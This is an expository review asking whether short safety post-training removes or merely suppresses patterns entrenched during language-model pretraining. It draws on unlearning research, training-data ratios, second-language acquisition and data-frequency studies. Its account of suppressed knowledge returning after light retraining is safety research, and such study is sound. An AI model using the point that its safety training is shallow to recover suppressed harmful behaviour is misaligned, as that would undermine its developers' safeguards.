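# Entrenched pretraining representations and the limits of safety post-training

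## The question, the argument and the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly everything it can do starts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Developers then train it again on much less material so that it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Safety post-training is the part of this later training that aims to make the model refuse such requests and behave well.

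It is unclear how far safety post-training, which is short, can undo what the long pretraining stage put in place. Adults who move abroad often speak the new language with the accent and some of the grammar of the old one. Researchers on language learning use the term "entrenchment" for the idea that learning a pattern can itself make the pattern resistant to change. A concept that appeared millions of times in a network's pretraining data, or earlier than almost anything else, might become entrenched in the same way. Safety post-training could then mask the old pattern with new behavior without removing it, and the old pattern could return.

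### The stages of training

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The loss penalizes poor predictions and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. For example, if the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is a single token, a model that gives it a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, while a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining run in which the average loss fell to roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent for the right token.

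Calculus supplies the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Practical training programs rescale these steps, but the idea is the same. The slope is computed only from the current batch of text, so the plain rule does not protect what the model learned from earlier batches. A token the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no slope, so the thousandth repetition of an easy fact moves the weights far less than the first.

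Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These are the amounts for the version with 7 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Stage | Amount | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific papers, code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Selected text, mathematics, code, instructions |
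| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | Long documents, plus midtraining data |
| Supervised examples | 45.4 billion tokens | Requests with good answers |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs | A better and a worse answer to each request |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | The model's own answers, with scores |

Pretraining tokens outnumber supervised tokens by about 130 to 1. Only 89,642 of the 2,268,468 supervised examples, about 4 percent, come from safety datasets. If those examples were of average length, the model was trained on some 3,300 tokens of pretraining text for every token of supervised safety data. The sister version, which answers without written reasoning, had only 3.4 billion tokens of supervised data, a ratio of over 1,700 to 1. Other open models have similar proportions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial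 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it for a model called SmolLM3, or roughly 300 to 1.

The stages are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that the term has no standard definition. Olmo 3's midtraining included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

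Supervised training uses the same loss as pretraining. Only the text differs: a request, followed by the answer that the developers want. Preference training works by comparison. A common method, direct preference optimization, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For each answer it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the model's present probability and the frozen copy's, and divides by the answer's length; call the result the answer's gain. The loss is then

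−log σ(β × (gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, set to 5 in Olmo 3. Both gains begin at zero, so the loss begins at 0.69. It falls as the better answer pulls ahead, and the slope falls with it, until a pair with a comfortable lead hardly moves the weights at all. The steps are tiny to begin with, since the peak learning rate in Olmo 3's preference training was nearly 4,000 times smaller than in its pretraining.

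*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) calls preference training the standard approach to making models safe. In Olmo 3, preference training served mostly to improve reasoning, and safety prompts made up about 6 percent of the preference data. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces answers, an automatic checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

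### Suppression, removal and replacement

Developers who want a model to lose something specific can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The forget set holds the examples that the method tries to remove, and the retain set holds those it tries to preserve. Krishnan and colleagues write the objective as a sum:

total loss = forget loss on the forget set + α × ordinary loss on the retain set

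The constant α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. The forget loss can be the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so that each step makes the right answer less likely. It can also be the ordinary loss on the reply "I don't know".

Suppose the forget set contains the fact about Canberra. Training of this kind can end in suppression, where the model says it doesn't know the capital of Australia but the link between Australia and Canberra is still in the weights. A true-or-false question may reveal that link, or a few training examples may restore the old answer.

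Removal is a much stronger result. However it is asked, the model has no more tendency to connect Canberra with the capital than a model that never read about it, and it takes just as long to learn the fact. Psychologists call the reduction in relearning time "savings". If a model that never read the fact needs 1,000 training steps to learn it and the treated model needs 100, the savings are 90 percent, and much of the fact must have survived. After true removal, the savings would be close to zero.

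Replacement substitutes a different claim for the original fact. Suppose the developers teach the model that Australia's capital is Melbourne. If the replacement is thorough, the model also places parliament and the foreign embassies in Melbourne, and the old answer is as hard to recover as it would be after removal. If the model answers "Melbourne" to the direct question but still directs a visitor to Canberra to see parliament, the old fact is still there and this is also a case of suppression.

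Researchers draw these lines in different places. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased if none of these can, even if light further training would restore some of it. Under the savings test, some of that erased knowledge is only suppressed. This stricter test seems better for safety, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further.

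There are also states in between. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from suppressed behaviour through weakened knowledge to true deletion. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes between a small output, a signal that an observer can still recover inside the network, and a weakened internal contribution. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. It acknowledges that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, so a method intended for removal may achieve only suppression.

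### The argument

The worry about safety post-training can be stated as an argument with four numbered premises, though the fourth is a conclusion drawn from the other three.

1. Concepts that a network meets often or early in pretraining gain a privileged place in it.
2. That place makes them costly to change later.
3. Safety post-training is too small, or too narrow, to pay the cost.
4. So safety post-training covers the old patterns and does not rewrite them.

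How often a model sees something in training is different from how early it first sees it. Most adults learned their childhood telephone number early but rarely use it now, while they may use a recently learned work password every day. In pretraining, frequency and earliness tend to go together. If documents arrive in random order, an item that occurs 1,000 times will first appear, on average, about a thousandth of the way through, whereas an item that occurs once will appear, on average, at the halfway mark. Finding that frequent concepts resist change therefore doesn't show whether frequency or order is responsible. The difference matters to developers because they would address frequency by changing how much of something the corpus contains, and order by changing when it appears in training.

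Each claim has its own supposed mechanism. Krishnan and colleagues hypothesise that frequent facts are harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. The mechanism for order comes from older work on how networks learn words, which *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) summarises. In a network with random weights, the units have middling activity, and errors change them readily. Training drives the units towards their extremes, where they barely respond even to a large error. In the classic S-shaped unit, with activity *a* between 0 and 1, the gradient passing through is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.01 when *a* is 0.99. Olmo 3 uses units whose activity has no upper limit, so this mechanism does not apply to it directly.

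Dependence might also cause entrenchment. If later learning builds on a concept, changing that concept would damage everything that depends on it. Much of arithmetic depends on counting, for example, though counting is not the most frequent thing in a corpus or necessarily the first thing a model learns. Entrenchment is different from a general loss of plasticity. Plasticity is how much a learner improves on new material for a fixed amount of training, and a network that had lost it would learn everything slowly, including subjects where it had no earlier learning to overcome.

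The kind of thing said to be entrenched also matters. A researcher can count the documents that mention a single fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement, shows up in almost every sentence, so no one could put together a forget set that contained it and little else. Behavioural dispositions are even harder to pin down. Pretraining text includes patient doctors and swindlers, and a pretrained model can continue in the manner of either. The model may therefore have no single disposition for post-training to overwrite, but many that are more or less likely to appear. Evidence about facts doesn't automatically settle questions about dispositions, which are the main concern of safety post-training.

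Ratios like 130 to 1 make Premise 3 plausible, and the superficial alignment hypothesis can be used to argue both for and against it. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly brings them to the surface. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by measuring the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. Their version is that a short program is enough for many tasks that are complex in themselves. Critics reply that a model often needs a lot of post-training to reach its best performance, and the precise version allows for this by fixing the target score in advance.

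If the hypothesis is right, a little safety data may be enough to change how a model behaves, so the ratio by itself doesn't establish premise 3. But if a short program can make that change, another might undo it.

The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to entrenchment. Once a model is likely to refuse, the loss on that refusal is low, whether or not the model still has the knowledge behind the forbidden answer. Training may leave an old pattern in place simply because nothing in the objective required removing it, and this could happen to a rare concept learned late as easily as to a common one learned early. Evidence that safety post-training is shallow therefore gives premises 1 and 2 little support on its own. Supporting them requires evidence that frequent or early concepts resist change more than comparable concepts that are rarer or learned later.

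### What the comparison with languages predicts

Linguists write L1 for the first language a learner acquires and L2 for one acquired later. In the comparison, pretraining corresponds to L1 and safety post-training to L2. Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later learning. It can help, as when two languages share vocabulary, or hinder, as when a speaker uses the first language's word order in the second. A critical period effect, whatever its cause, is either worse learning of an L2 when exposure starts later or better retention of an L1 once a person has used it past childhood.

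The comparison with second-language learning leads to predictions that researchers can test. With the total amount of training held equal, the same safety examples should help less after a long pretraining than if they had been included from the start. Old patterns should survive after the pretraining text stops, and should return after a little retraining. They should also show most where safety data is thin, such as in unusual requests, much as an accent comes out on unfamiliar words. The two cases differ in that a language teacher adds a second language without trying to remove the first, while safety post-training is meant to stop some of the old behaviour.

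Constantinescu and colleagues set out a strong version of the underlying theory, on which critical period effects follow necessarily from successful statistical learning. A single learner that succeeds without these effects would refute it. Neural networks are also known to suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which they rapidly lose earlier learning when trained on something else. If forgetting dominates, old patterns should be fragile rather than entrenched, and developers should worry more about erasing useful knowledge than about failing to dislodge harmful knowledge. But a network might also stop producing an old answer quickly and then relearn it quickly, which is called high savings. In that case, the model's behaviour would show forgetting even though the old pattern remained entrenched in its weights.

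## Entrenchment and transfer in language learning

Long before large language models existed, the linguist Ronald Langacker proposed that each use of a word or structure entrenches it a little more firmly in the speaker's mind, so common ones become more entrenched than rare ones. His proposal concerns frequency and gives no special weight to what a person learned first. Most of the evidence for it comes from a mistake children make with verbs. Interference from a first language and the trouble adults have with a second one are separate findings from different experiments.

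### Common verbs and new sentences

Some English verbs can be used with or without an object, as in "The man rolled the ball" (transitive) and "The ball rolled" (intransitive). A child who notices this pattern can hear "The vase broke" and produce "Daddy broke the vase" without ever having heard it. But the child can also wrongly turn "The baby giggled" into "Daddy giggled the baby", and young children do say things like "Don't giggle me". Parents correct some of these errors, but probably too few to explain why children eventually stop making them.

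According to the entrenchment hypothesis, each time a child hears "giggle" in an ordinary sentence, she gets slight evidence against odd uses such as "giggle the baby" (meaning "make the baby giggle"). After thousands of sentences with "laugh", she would surely have heard "laugh the baby" if English allowed it. She has less evidence about "giggle" because it is rarer. People should therefore find an error with a rare verb more acceptable than the same error with a common verb of similar meaning.

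Brooks, Tomasello and colleagues (1999), in *Young children's overgeneralizations with fixed transitivity verbs*, tested 72 children in three age groups: three, four to five, and eight. Puppets performed four actions, each of which could be described with two verbs, one more familiar to young children than the other. The experimenters asked questions that encouraged the children to overgeneralize. Children in every age group did so more often with the less familiar verb. Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of verb semantic class and verb frequency (entrenchment)*, asked children and adults to rate sentences instead. Their preference for correct over incorrect sentences was strongest for common verbs, weaker for rare verbs and weakest for invented ones.

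A larger rating study, *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015), tested 72 children aged five or six, 72 aged nine or ten, and 72 adults. Participants watched short cartoons, heard a sentence about each one and rated the sentence on a row of five faces from sad to happy. The experimenters told the children that a talking toy dog was learning English and needed their help. Most verbs came in pairs of one common and one rare verb, such as "laugh" and "giggle" or "carry" and "haul". The analysis covered errors with 32 verbs, and verb frequencies came from 200 million words of British television subtitles.

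Adults' ratings of the errors fell by 0.16 points for each unit of log frequency, and those of the nine- and ten-year-olds fell by 0.13. If the logarithms are natural, as the size of the other figures implies, adults rated errors almost 0.4 points lower when the verb was ten times as common, a modest but real effect on a five-point scale. The youngest group showed no effect, which is puzzling because children of the same age did in the 2008 study, as did three-year-olds with the puppets.

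Under a rival explanation, called pre-emption, only a competing expression with the same meaning counts against an error. Hearing "Daddy made the baby giggle" would teach a child to avoid "Daddy giggled the baby", because the speaker could have used the shorter form and didn't. Hearing "The baby giggled" would teach her nothing about that error, whereas under entrenchment both sentences count against it.

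Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, found support for pre-emption using invented verbs. Some children heard only "Ernie's meeking the car", while others also heard the verb in the passive. When asked what was happening with the car, the second group could answer "It's getting meeked", so they had less need to say "It's meeking". Hearing the passive helped only children aged four and a half or older avoid "It's meeking". In their 2015 study of real verbs, however, Ambridge and colleagues found no sign of pre-emption at any age. One likely reason is that children rarely hear the competing sentences. The "made the baby giggle" pattern accounts for only 0.4 percent of uses in speech to children.

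Entrenchment and pre-emption are hard to separate in natural language because a verb that is common overall is usually common in the competing pattern too. In one earlier study, the correlation between the two counts was 0.9. Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed the older data and found that both effects almost always appear when tested alone but can rarely be told apart for sentences like these. The effects were easier to separate for errors such as "unsqueeze", where entrenchment would come from hearing "squeeze" and pre-emption from hearing "release", a different word with its own frequency. Both effects appeared in that case. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, which compared five languages, found frequency effects in English, Japanese, Hindi and Hebrew, but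 only patchy ones in the Mayan language K'iche', for which there was little text to count. It could not separate the two explanations either.

In *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, Samara and colleagues (2023) invented small languages to test the two mechanisms separately. Some learners received only the evidence that pre-emption requires, and others only the evidence that entrenchment requires. Across five studies, the pre-emption group learned to dislike the missing combinations. The entrenchment group did not, and three of the five studies found positive evidence that entrenchment had no effect.

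That experiment is the cleanest test of the causes, and its result counts against frequency as the only one. It doesn't settle the question for real languages, because no experiment can give people anything like the exposure they have had to a word such as "laugh". The safest conclusion is that people are more reluctant to use common verbs in new ways than rare ones, and that competition between expressions with the same meaning explains at least part of this reluctance.

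A larger gap for the argument about pretraining is that none of these studies tried to change what a child had already learned. They measured reluctance to extend a verb to a new pattern, and a child who rejects "giggled the baby" might accept it after hearing it a dozen times. Testing resistance to change would mean teaching children the new use with common and rare verbs and counting how many examples each verb needed before they accepted it. Children also tend to learn common verbs early, so even the natural frequency effect could partly be an effect of the order in which they learned the verbs.

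### How a first language helps and hinders

The psychologists Brian MacWhinney and Elizabeth Bates developed the Competition Model to explain how people work out who did what to whom. As *Modeling Input Factors in Second Language Acquisition of the English Article Construction* describes it, forms such as word order serve as cues to meaning. The cues most worth attending to differ between languages.

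The German sentence "Die Katze jagt der Hund" means that the dog is chasing the cat. The article "der" marks "Hund" as the subject (as an object it would be "den Hund"), while "die" fits either role. Word for word, the sentence reads "the cat chases the dog", so an English speaker who has just learned the vocabulary will probably take the cat to be the chaser.

The model gives each cue a validity, which is its availability (how often the cue is present) multiplied by its reliability (how often it is right when present). Suppose, with invented figures, that a learner meets 100 German sentences that each have a subject and an object. The subject comes first in 80 of them, so word order is always available, is right 80 percent of the time and has a validity of 0.80. The articles show which noun is the subject in only 60 sentences but are right in all 60, so their validity is 0.60. Word order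 has the higher validity, but the articles are right whenever the two cues disagree. The model predicts that experienced speakers learn to follow whichever cue is right in such conflicts.

English nouns have no such articles, and their order is nearly always a reliable guide, so English speakers start learning German relying heavily on word order. In the invented example, that habit gives them the right answer in 80 sentences out of 100. They can discover that something is wrong only from the other 20, and they may be able to guess some of those from context. A first-language habit can therefore last a long time because it mostly works, even if it isn't especially hard to change.

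*Looks at what isn't there* explains that, in MacWhinney's later version of the model, L2 forms enter mental maps that L1 patterns already occupy and line up with the nearest L1 forms. On this account, mismatches cause some interference even in highly proficient speakers. For example, Croatian uses two negative words where standard English uses one, so the model predicts that Croatian speakers learning English will process such negation more slowly and less accurately.

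Recordings of brain activity provide some support. In *Negative Transfer Effects on L2 Word Order Processing*, native Spanish speakers read Basque, which usually puts the verb at the end. They processed less common Basque word orders by the rules of Spanish, which made sentences in the Spanish order easier for them, although the same kind of transfer counts as interference elsewhere. The results do not rule out other accounts, including one in which learners start with their whole first-language grammar but remain fully able to revise it.

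A first language can also give learners a broad head start. In the first months of learning, adults do better than children who receive comparable lessons. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, suggest that adults use conscious strategies and carry over what they know about their first language. Transfer can also be quite specific. In their own online test of English grammar, with 669,498 participants, people's mistakes reflected their native languages well enough for a program to guess those languages from their answers. Yet among people with at least 30 years of English, speakers of Uralic, Slavic, West Germanic, Romance and Chinese languages reached much the same level, after accounting for starting age and experience, though the samples could reveal only fairly large differences. The first language seems to affect which mistakes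 people make more than how many they are left with, which counts somewhat against the view that mismatch with the first language holds adult learners back.

### Native and foreign sounds

Commitment to a first language begins before a child can speak. Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested infants from English-speaking homes on two Hindi consonants that sound alike to most English-speaking adults. Infants of six to eight months could tell them apart as well as adult Hindi speakers could, but infants of ten to twelve months could not, according to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*. *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition* puts the change at around six months for vowels and ten to twelve months for consonants.

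Patricia Kuhl, a speech scientist, explained this narrowing as native language neural commitment. *Early Development of Neural Speech Encoding Depends on Age* describes her proposal that exposure to a language builds dedicated neural networks that code its patterns and make other languages harder to learn. This is close to the first two premises of the argument about pretraining, applied to sounds. Her proposal does not explain why even very young infants cannot hear some of the contrasts in the world's languages.

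Such a commitment to native sounds may help infants learn words. *Predicting language outcome at birth* reviews research in which seven-month-olds who were better at telling native sounds apart had larger spoken vocabularies at 18 and 24 months, while those who were better at telling foreign sounds apart had smaller ones. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if word learning builds on native sound categories. Those categories would then resist change partly because later learning depends on them.

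Learning a first language can make some foreign sounds hard to tell apart in adulthood. Japanese has one consonant in the range of sounds that English divides into "r" and "l", and adults who grew up speaking it often cannot hear the difference between "rock" and "lock". *High variability phonetic training in adaptive adverse conditions* describes several explanations. Catherine Best proposes that listeners assimilate the foreign sounds to native categories that don't fit them. Kuhl proposes that a native category acts like a magnet, making nearby sounds seem more alike than they are. James Flege adds that a listener who doesn't notice the difference never forms a new category for the foreign sound.

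All three attribute the difficulty to foreign sounds that are close to a native one. *Embodied Speech* adds that the further a foreign sound is from any native sound, the more readily an adult forms a new category for it. A general loss of the ability to learn sounds would not produce this pattern.

Training recovers part of what infants lose, although early attempts were discouraging. Winifred Strange and Sibylla Dittmann trained Japanese speakers on computer-generated sounds ranging from "rock" to "lock", with immediate feedback. The learners improved on these sounds and on a new artificial series from "rake" to "lake", but *High or low?* reports that they were no better with natural recordings of words. Their training had used one synthetic voice and one phonetic context. A later experiment used natural words from six speakers, with "r" and "l" in a range of positions. *The effects of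 high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* reports that the improvement carried over to new words and new speakers. *Shifting Perceptual Weights in L2 Vowel Identification after Training* reports that, in further work with varied words and voices, the gains were still present three months later.

Adults can therefore change an old sound system, at least in part, and keep the change. How well their learning transferred seems to have depended on the variety of the examples. However, *The Role of Temporal Acoustic Exaggeration in High Variability Phonetic Training* claims improvement only for some non-native sounds, and improvement is a weaker result than native-level hearing.

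### The age at which learning starts

The ability to learn grammar declines more slowly. In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport published a now-classic study of immigrants to the United States who had started learning English at different ages. A later start correlated strongly with lower scores on a grammar test among those who started before 16 (−0.87), but only weakly among those who started after 16 (−0.16). Even people who had started at eight to ten fell short of native speakers, which suggested that the window for learning grammar to a native level closed in childhood.

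The study had 69 participants. Hartshorne and colleagues simulated thousands of studies of that size by drawing people at random from their own much larger sample. The results varied so widely that the conflicting findings of earlier researchers could all have been due to chance. Published estimates of when the sensitive period ends vary, and *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites one of three and a half years.

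The level people finally reach also says little about how quickly they learn at any given age. Suppose mastery takes twelve years of fast learning and fast learning stops at 18. Everyone who starts after the age of six will then fall short, even though nothing about their ability changes at six. To get around this, Hartshorne and colleagues modelled learning as a process that continues over a lifetime:

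proficiency = 1 − e^(−E × R)

Here R is the learning rate added up over the years since the person first met English, *e* is about 2.718, and E is how much English the person hears compared with a native speaker. If the rate is 0.1 a year and halves at age 17.4, and E is 1 for everyone, then after 30 years of learning, a person who started at birth will have reached 91 percent of full mastery, compared with 85 percent for someone who started at ten and 78 percent for someone who started at twenty.

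The model that best fit the real data had a learning rate that stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. It explained 89 percent of the variation, compared with 66 percent for a rate that never changed and 70 percent for one that dropped once and stayed at the lower level. People who moved into an English-speaking environment before age ten to twelve reached about the same level as those bilingual from birth, while people who started later ended up lower. Even native speakers kept improving until about 30, which few people expected.

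The original equation favoured sudden drops, so researchers soon asked whether the sharp break was real. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects that the critical period*, added 461,903 people, weighted the test questions by how much each revealed about ability, and let the learning rate follow a more flexible curve. Their four estimates of the age at which the rate had fallen to 95 percent of its starting value ranged from 17.9 to 18.3, each plus or minus about a year.

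Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*. The original analysis had fitted a single learning-rate curve to native speakers, immigrants and people who learned English outside English-speaking countries. When they analysed the groups separately, a smooth curve fitted monolinguals, bilinguals and early immersion learners better than one with a break, but this was not true of learners outside English-speaking countries. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* concludes that a single critical age of 17.4 for everyone is an artefact.

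This objection seems the more serious one. A flexible curve shows that the break doesn't come from the choice of equation, but it can't show that every group shares the break if the analysis fits the same curve to them all. Vanhove (2013) had already gone further in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*. He reanalysed two smaller datasets, found that the age patterns a critical period predicts were not consistent across languages, and concluded that no such period governs second-language learning.

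The evidence is secure that people who start learning a language later tend to reach lower proficiency, but not that all learners share a sharp cutoff. Starting age was also not randomly assigned, and Chen and Hartshorne acknowledge that education and family wealth may differ between early and late starters. The participants were people who chose to take a grammar quiz online.

### Why later starters fall behind

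The maturational explanation is that the brain becomes less able to learn language as it develops, whatever the person has learned before. If the decline begins at 17 or 18, as estimated, the cause can't be the loss of neurons in early childhood or the hormones of puberty. Hartshorne and colleagues also found no earlier decline in girls, who reach puberty before boys. But the brain keeps changing throughout adolescence, so later changes could be responsible.

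Deaf people who had little access to any language in early childhood offer a different kind of evidence. Rachel Mayberry and Robert Kluender, in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, distinguish learning a first language late from learning a second language late. Late first-language learners do sharply worse the longer they grow up without language. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age* found that late exposure affects even basic word order in American Sign Language, which children with normal exposure use correctly as soon as they produce full sentences. Because no earlier language could have interfered with their learning, these learners' difficulties support maturation as the explanation, although years without language may also harm a child's development in other ways.

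According to the experiential explanation, the more firmly the first language is in place, the harder it is to learn another. In its usual form, this predicts that the learning rate starts to decline early and declines further with every year of L1 use. A constant rate up to age 17 would contradict that. Hartshorne and colleagues allow that interference could build up unevenly, as it can in network simulations. If van der Slik and colleagues are right that the decline is smooth in early immersion learners, the gradual version becomes plausible again. The same smooth curve in monolinguals is harder to explain this way, because they had no other language to interfere with their English. However, most of them answered nearly every question correctly, so it is hard to measure a change in learning rate from their scores.

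The social explanation is that in many countries people leave school, start work or specialise in a subject at 17 or 18, and so have less time, opportunity or reason to study a language. This would fit the exception in the reanalysis, since many people who learn English outside English-speaking countries learn it at school. Societies might instead have placed these transitions at the age when young people's brains change. Comparing countries with different school-leaving ages, or people on different educational tracks within one country, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

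More than one of these explanations may be true, but only the experiential one, in which earlier learning itself causes the resistance, is entrenchment in the sense that matters for the argument about pretraining. An age effect in people therefore doesn't support premise 1 until someone has separated the effect of the first language from the effects of growing up and leaving school.

### What a network would have to reproduce

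These findings have different causes, so a neural network could match one without matching the rest. The comparison therefore needs a separate test for each finding.

| Finding in people | Matching result in a network |
|---|---|
| People resist new uses of common verbs more than of rare ones | Frequent items need more retraining than rare items first met at the same point |
| A competing expression with the same meaning discourages an error | Examples of a direct alternative work better than equally many unrelated examples |
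| L1 patterns help where languages match and hinder where they differ | Earlier training speeds up some later learning and slows down the rest, depending on overlap |
| Foreign sounds close to native ones are the hardest | Interference is greatest for patterns that nearly match old ones |
| Practice with varied voices carries over to new speakers | Varied retraining changes untrained cases, and narrow retraining does not |
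| Adults learn faster at first but finish lower | A longer-trained network starts quickly on new material and then levels off too soon |
| People who use an L1 past childhood usually keep it, while children adopted abroad can stop speaking theirs | Old patterns survive without practice only after long enough training |

The combination of a fast start and a low finish is especially demanding, because a general loss of plasticity would not produce it.

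## How frequency in training data shapes what a model knows and keeps

Researchers can search the whole training corpus of an open language model to count how often something appears, and they can edit the corpus and train the model again. Neither is possible in research on people. Most of this work is about whether a model knows things better when they appear more often in its training data. A smaller and newer body of work is about whether the model also keeps that knowledge better, which matters more for entrenchment.

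### Frequent facts are easier to recall

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares how accurately models answer factual questions with how many relevant documents their pretraining data contains. For the question of where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

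The relationship is roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in documents adds about the same number of percentage points. If the higher figure is taken as exactly 55 percent, three tenfold steps add 30 points, so

accuracy ≈ 15 + 10 × log₁₀(number of documents)

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of documents about a fact adds ten points of accuracy, so a gain that takes 90 more documents when starting from 10 takes 90,000 more when starting from 10,000. Similarly, a developer who deleted nine-tenths of the documents about a very common fact would lower accuracy by only ten points.

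People who could consult the relevant Wikipedia pages did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, although the deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The counts of relevant documents are rough, since only about 60 percent of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything useful for the question.

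The pattern extends beyond facts. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested arithmetic and unit conversion. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth, even though the rules of arithmetic are the same for every number. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that link images with text, rather than language models. Across 4,029 concepts, they found that performance on a concept rose log-linearly with its frequency in the training data. The trend persisted when they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test images.

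Recent work adds model size to the formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored from 0 to 1 how accurate and relevant the references were. The best fit for 16 models was

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. With 405 billion weights the scores become 0.81 and 0.35. A tenfold increase in model size helps as much as making the topic over 1,600 times as common.

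Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural dropout. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation in scores. This relationship is a correlation, and S counts publications because they had no access to the models' training data.

A model may score low on questions about facts it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions about the same facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

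Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Without written reasoning, it could recall 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Letting the model reason first cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. In the strongest models, frequency now seems to affect recall more than storage, if page visits are a fair guide to frequency. A model's failure to answer therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

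Some measures show no clear effect of frequency. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and tested whether the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost more accuracy when the original names were common. The correlation was −0.10, with an uncertainty range that included zero. An average count of names may be too crude a measure of how often the facts in each document appeared in the training data.

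### How repetition builds up a memory

Frequency may also affect how a model stores a fact. A network represents each word in context as a long list of numbers. For some types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear formula can turn the list for any musician into a close approximation of the list that produces the answer. Researchers call this a linear representation. They can test it by editing the list for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument.

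Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how often such edits worked for different types of fact. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of a fact, such as a musician and an instrument, occurred together in pretraining. In a model with 7 billion weights, edits worked almost every time once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times. For a model with 1 billion weights, the threshold was about 4,000. How early in pretraining a type of fact reached this count made no difference, which suggests that frequency matters more than the order of the data.

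The thresholds come from only three models, and a model can know a fact without representing it linearly. Given a few examples, one model named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, though edits worked only 44 percent of the time. The edits change the network's activity while it runs without changing its weights, so they don't measure resistance to training. But they show that a very common association can be easy to redirect.

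Researchers can also follow a single fact as a model learns it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of partly trained models, adding passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right words jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text.

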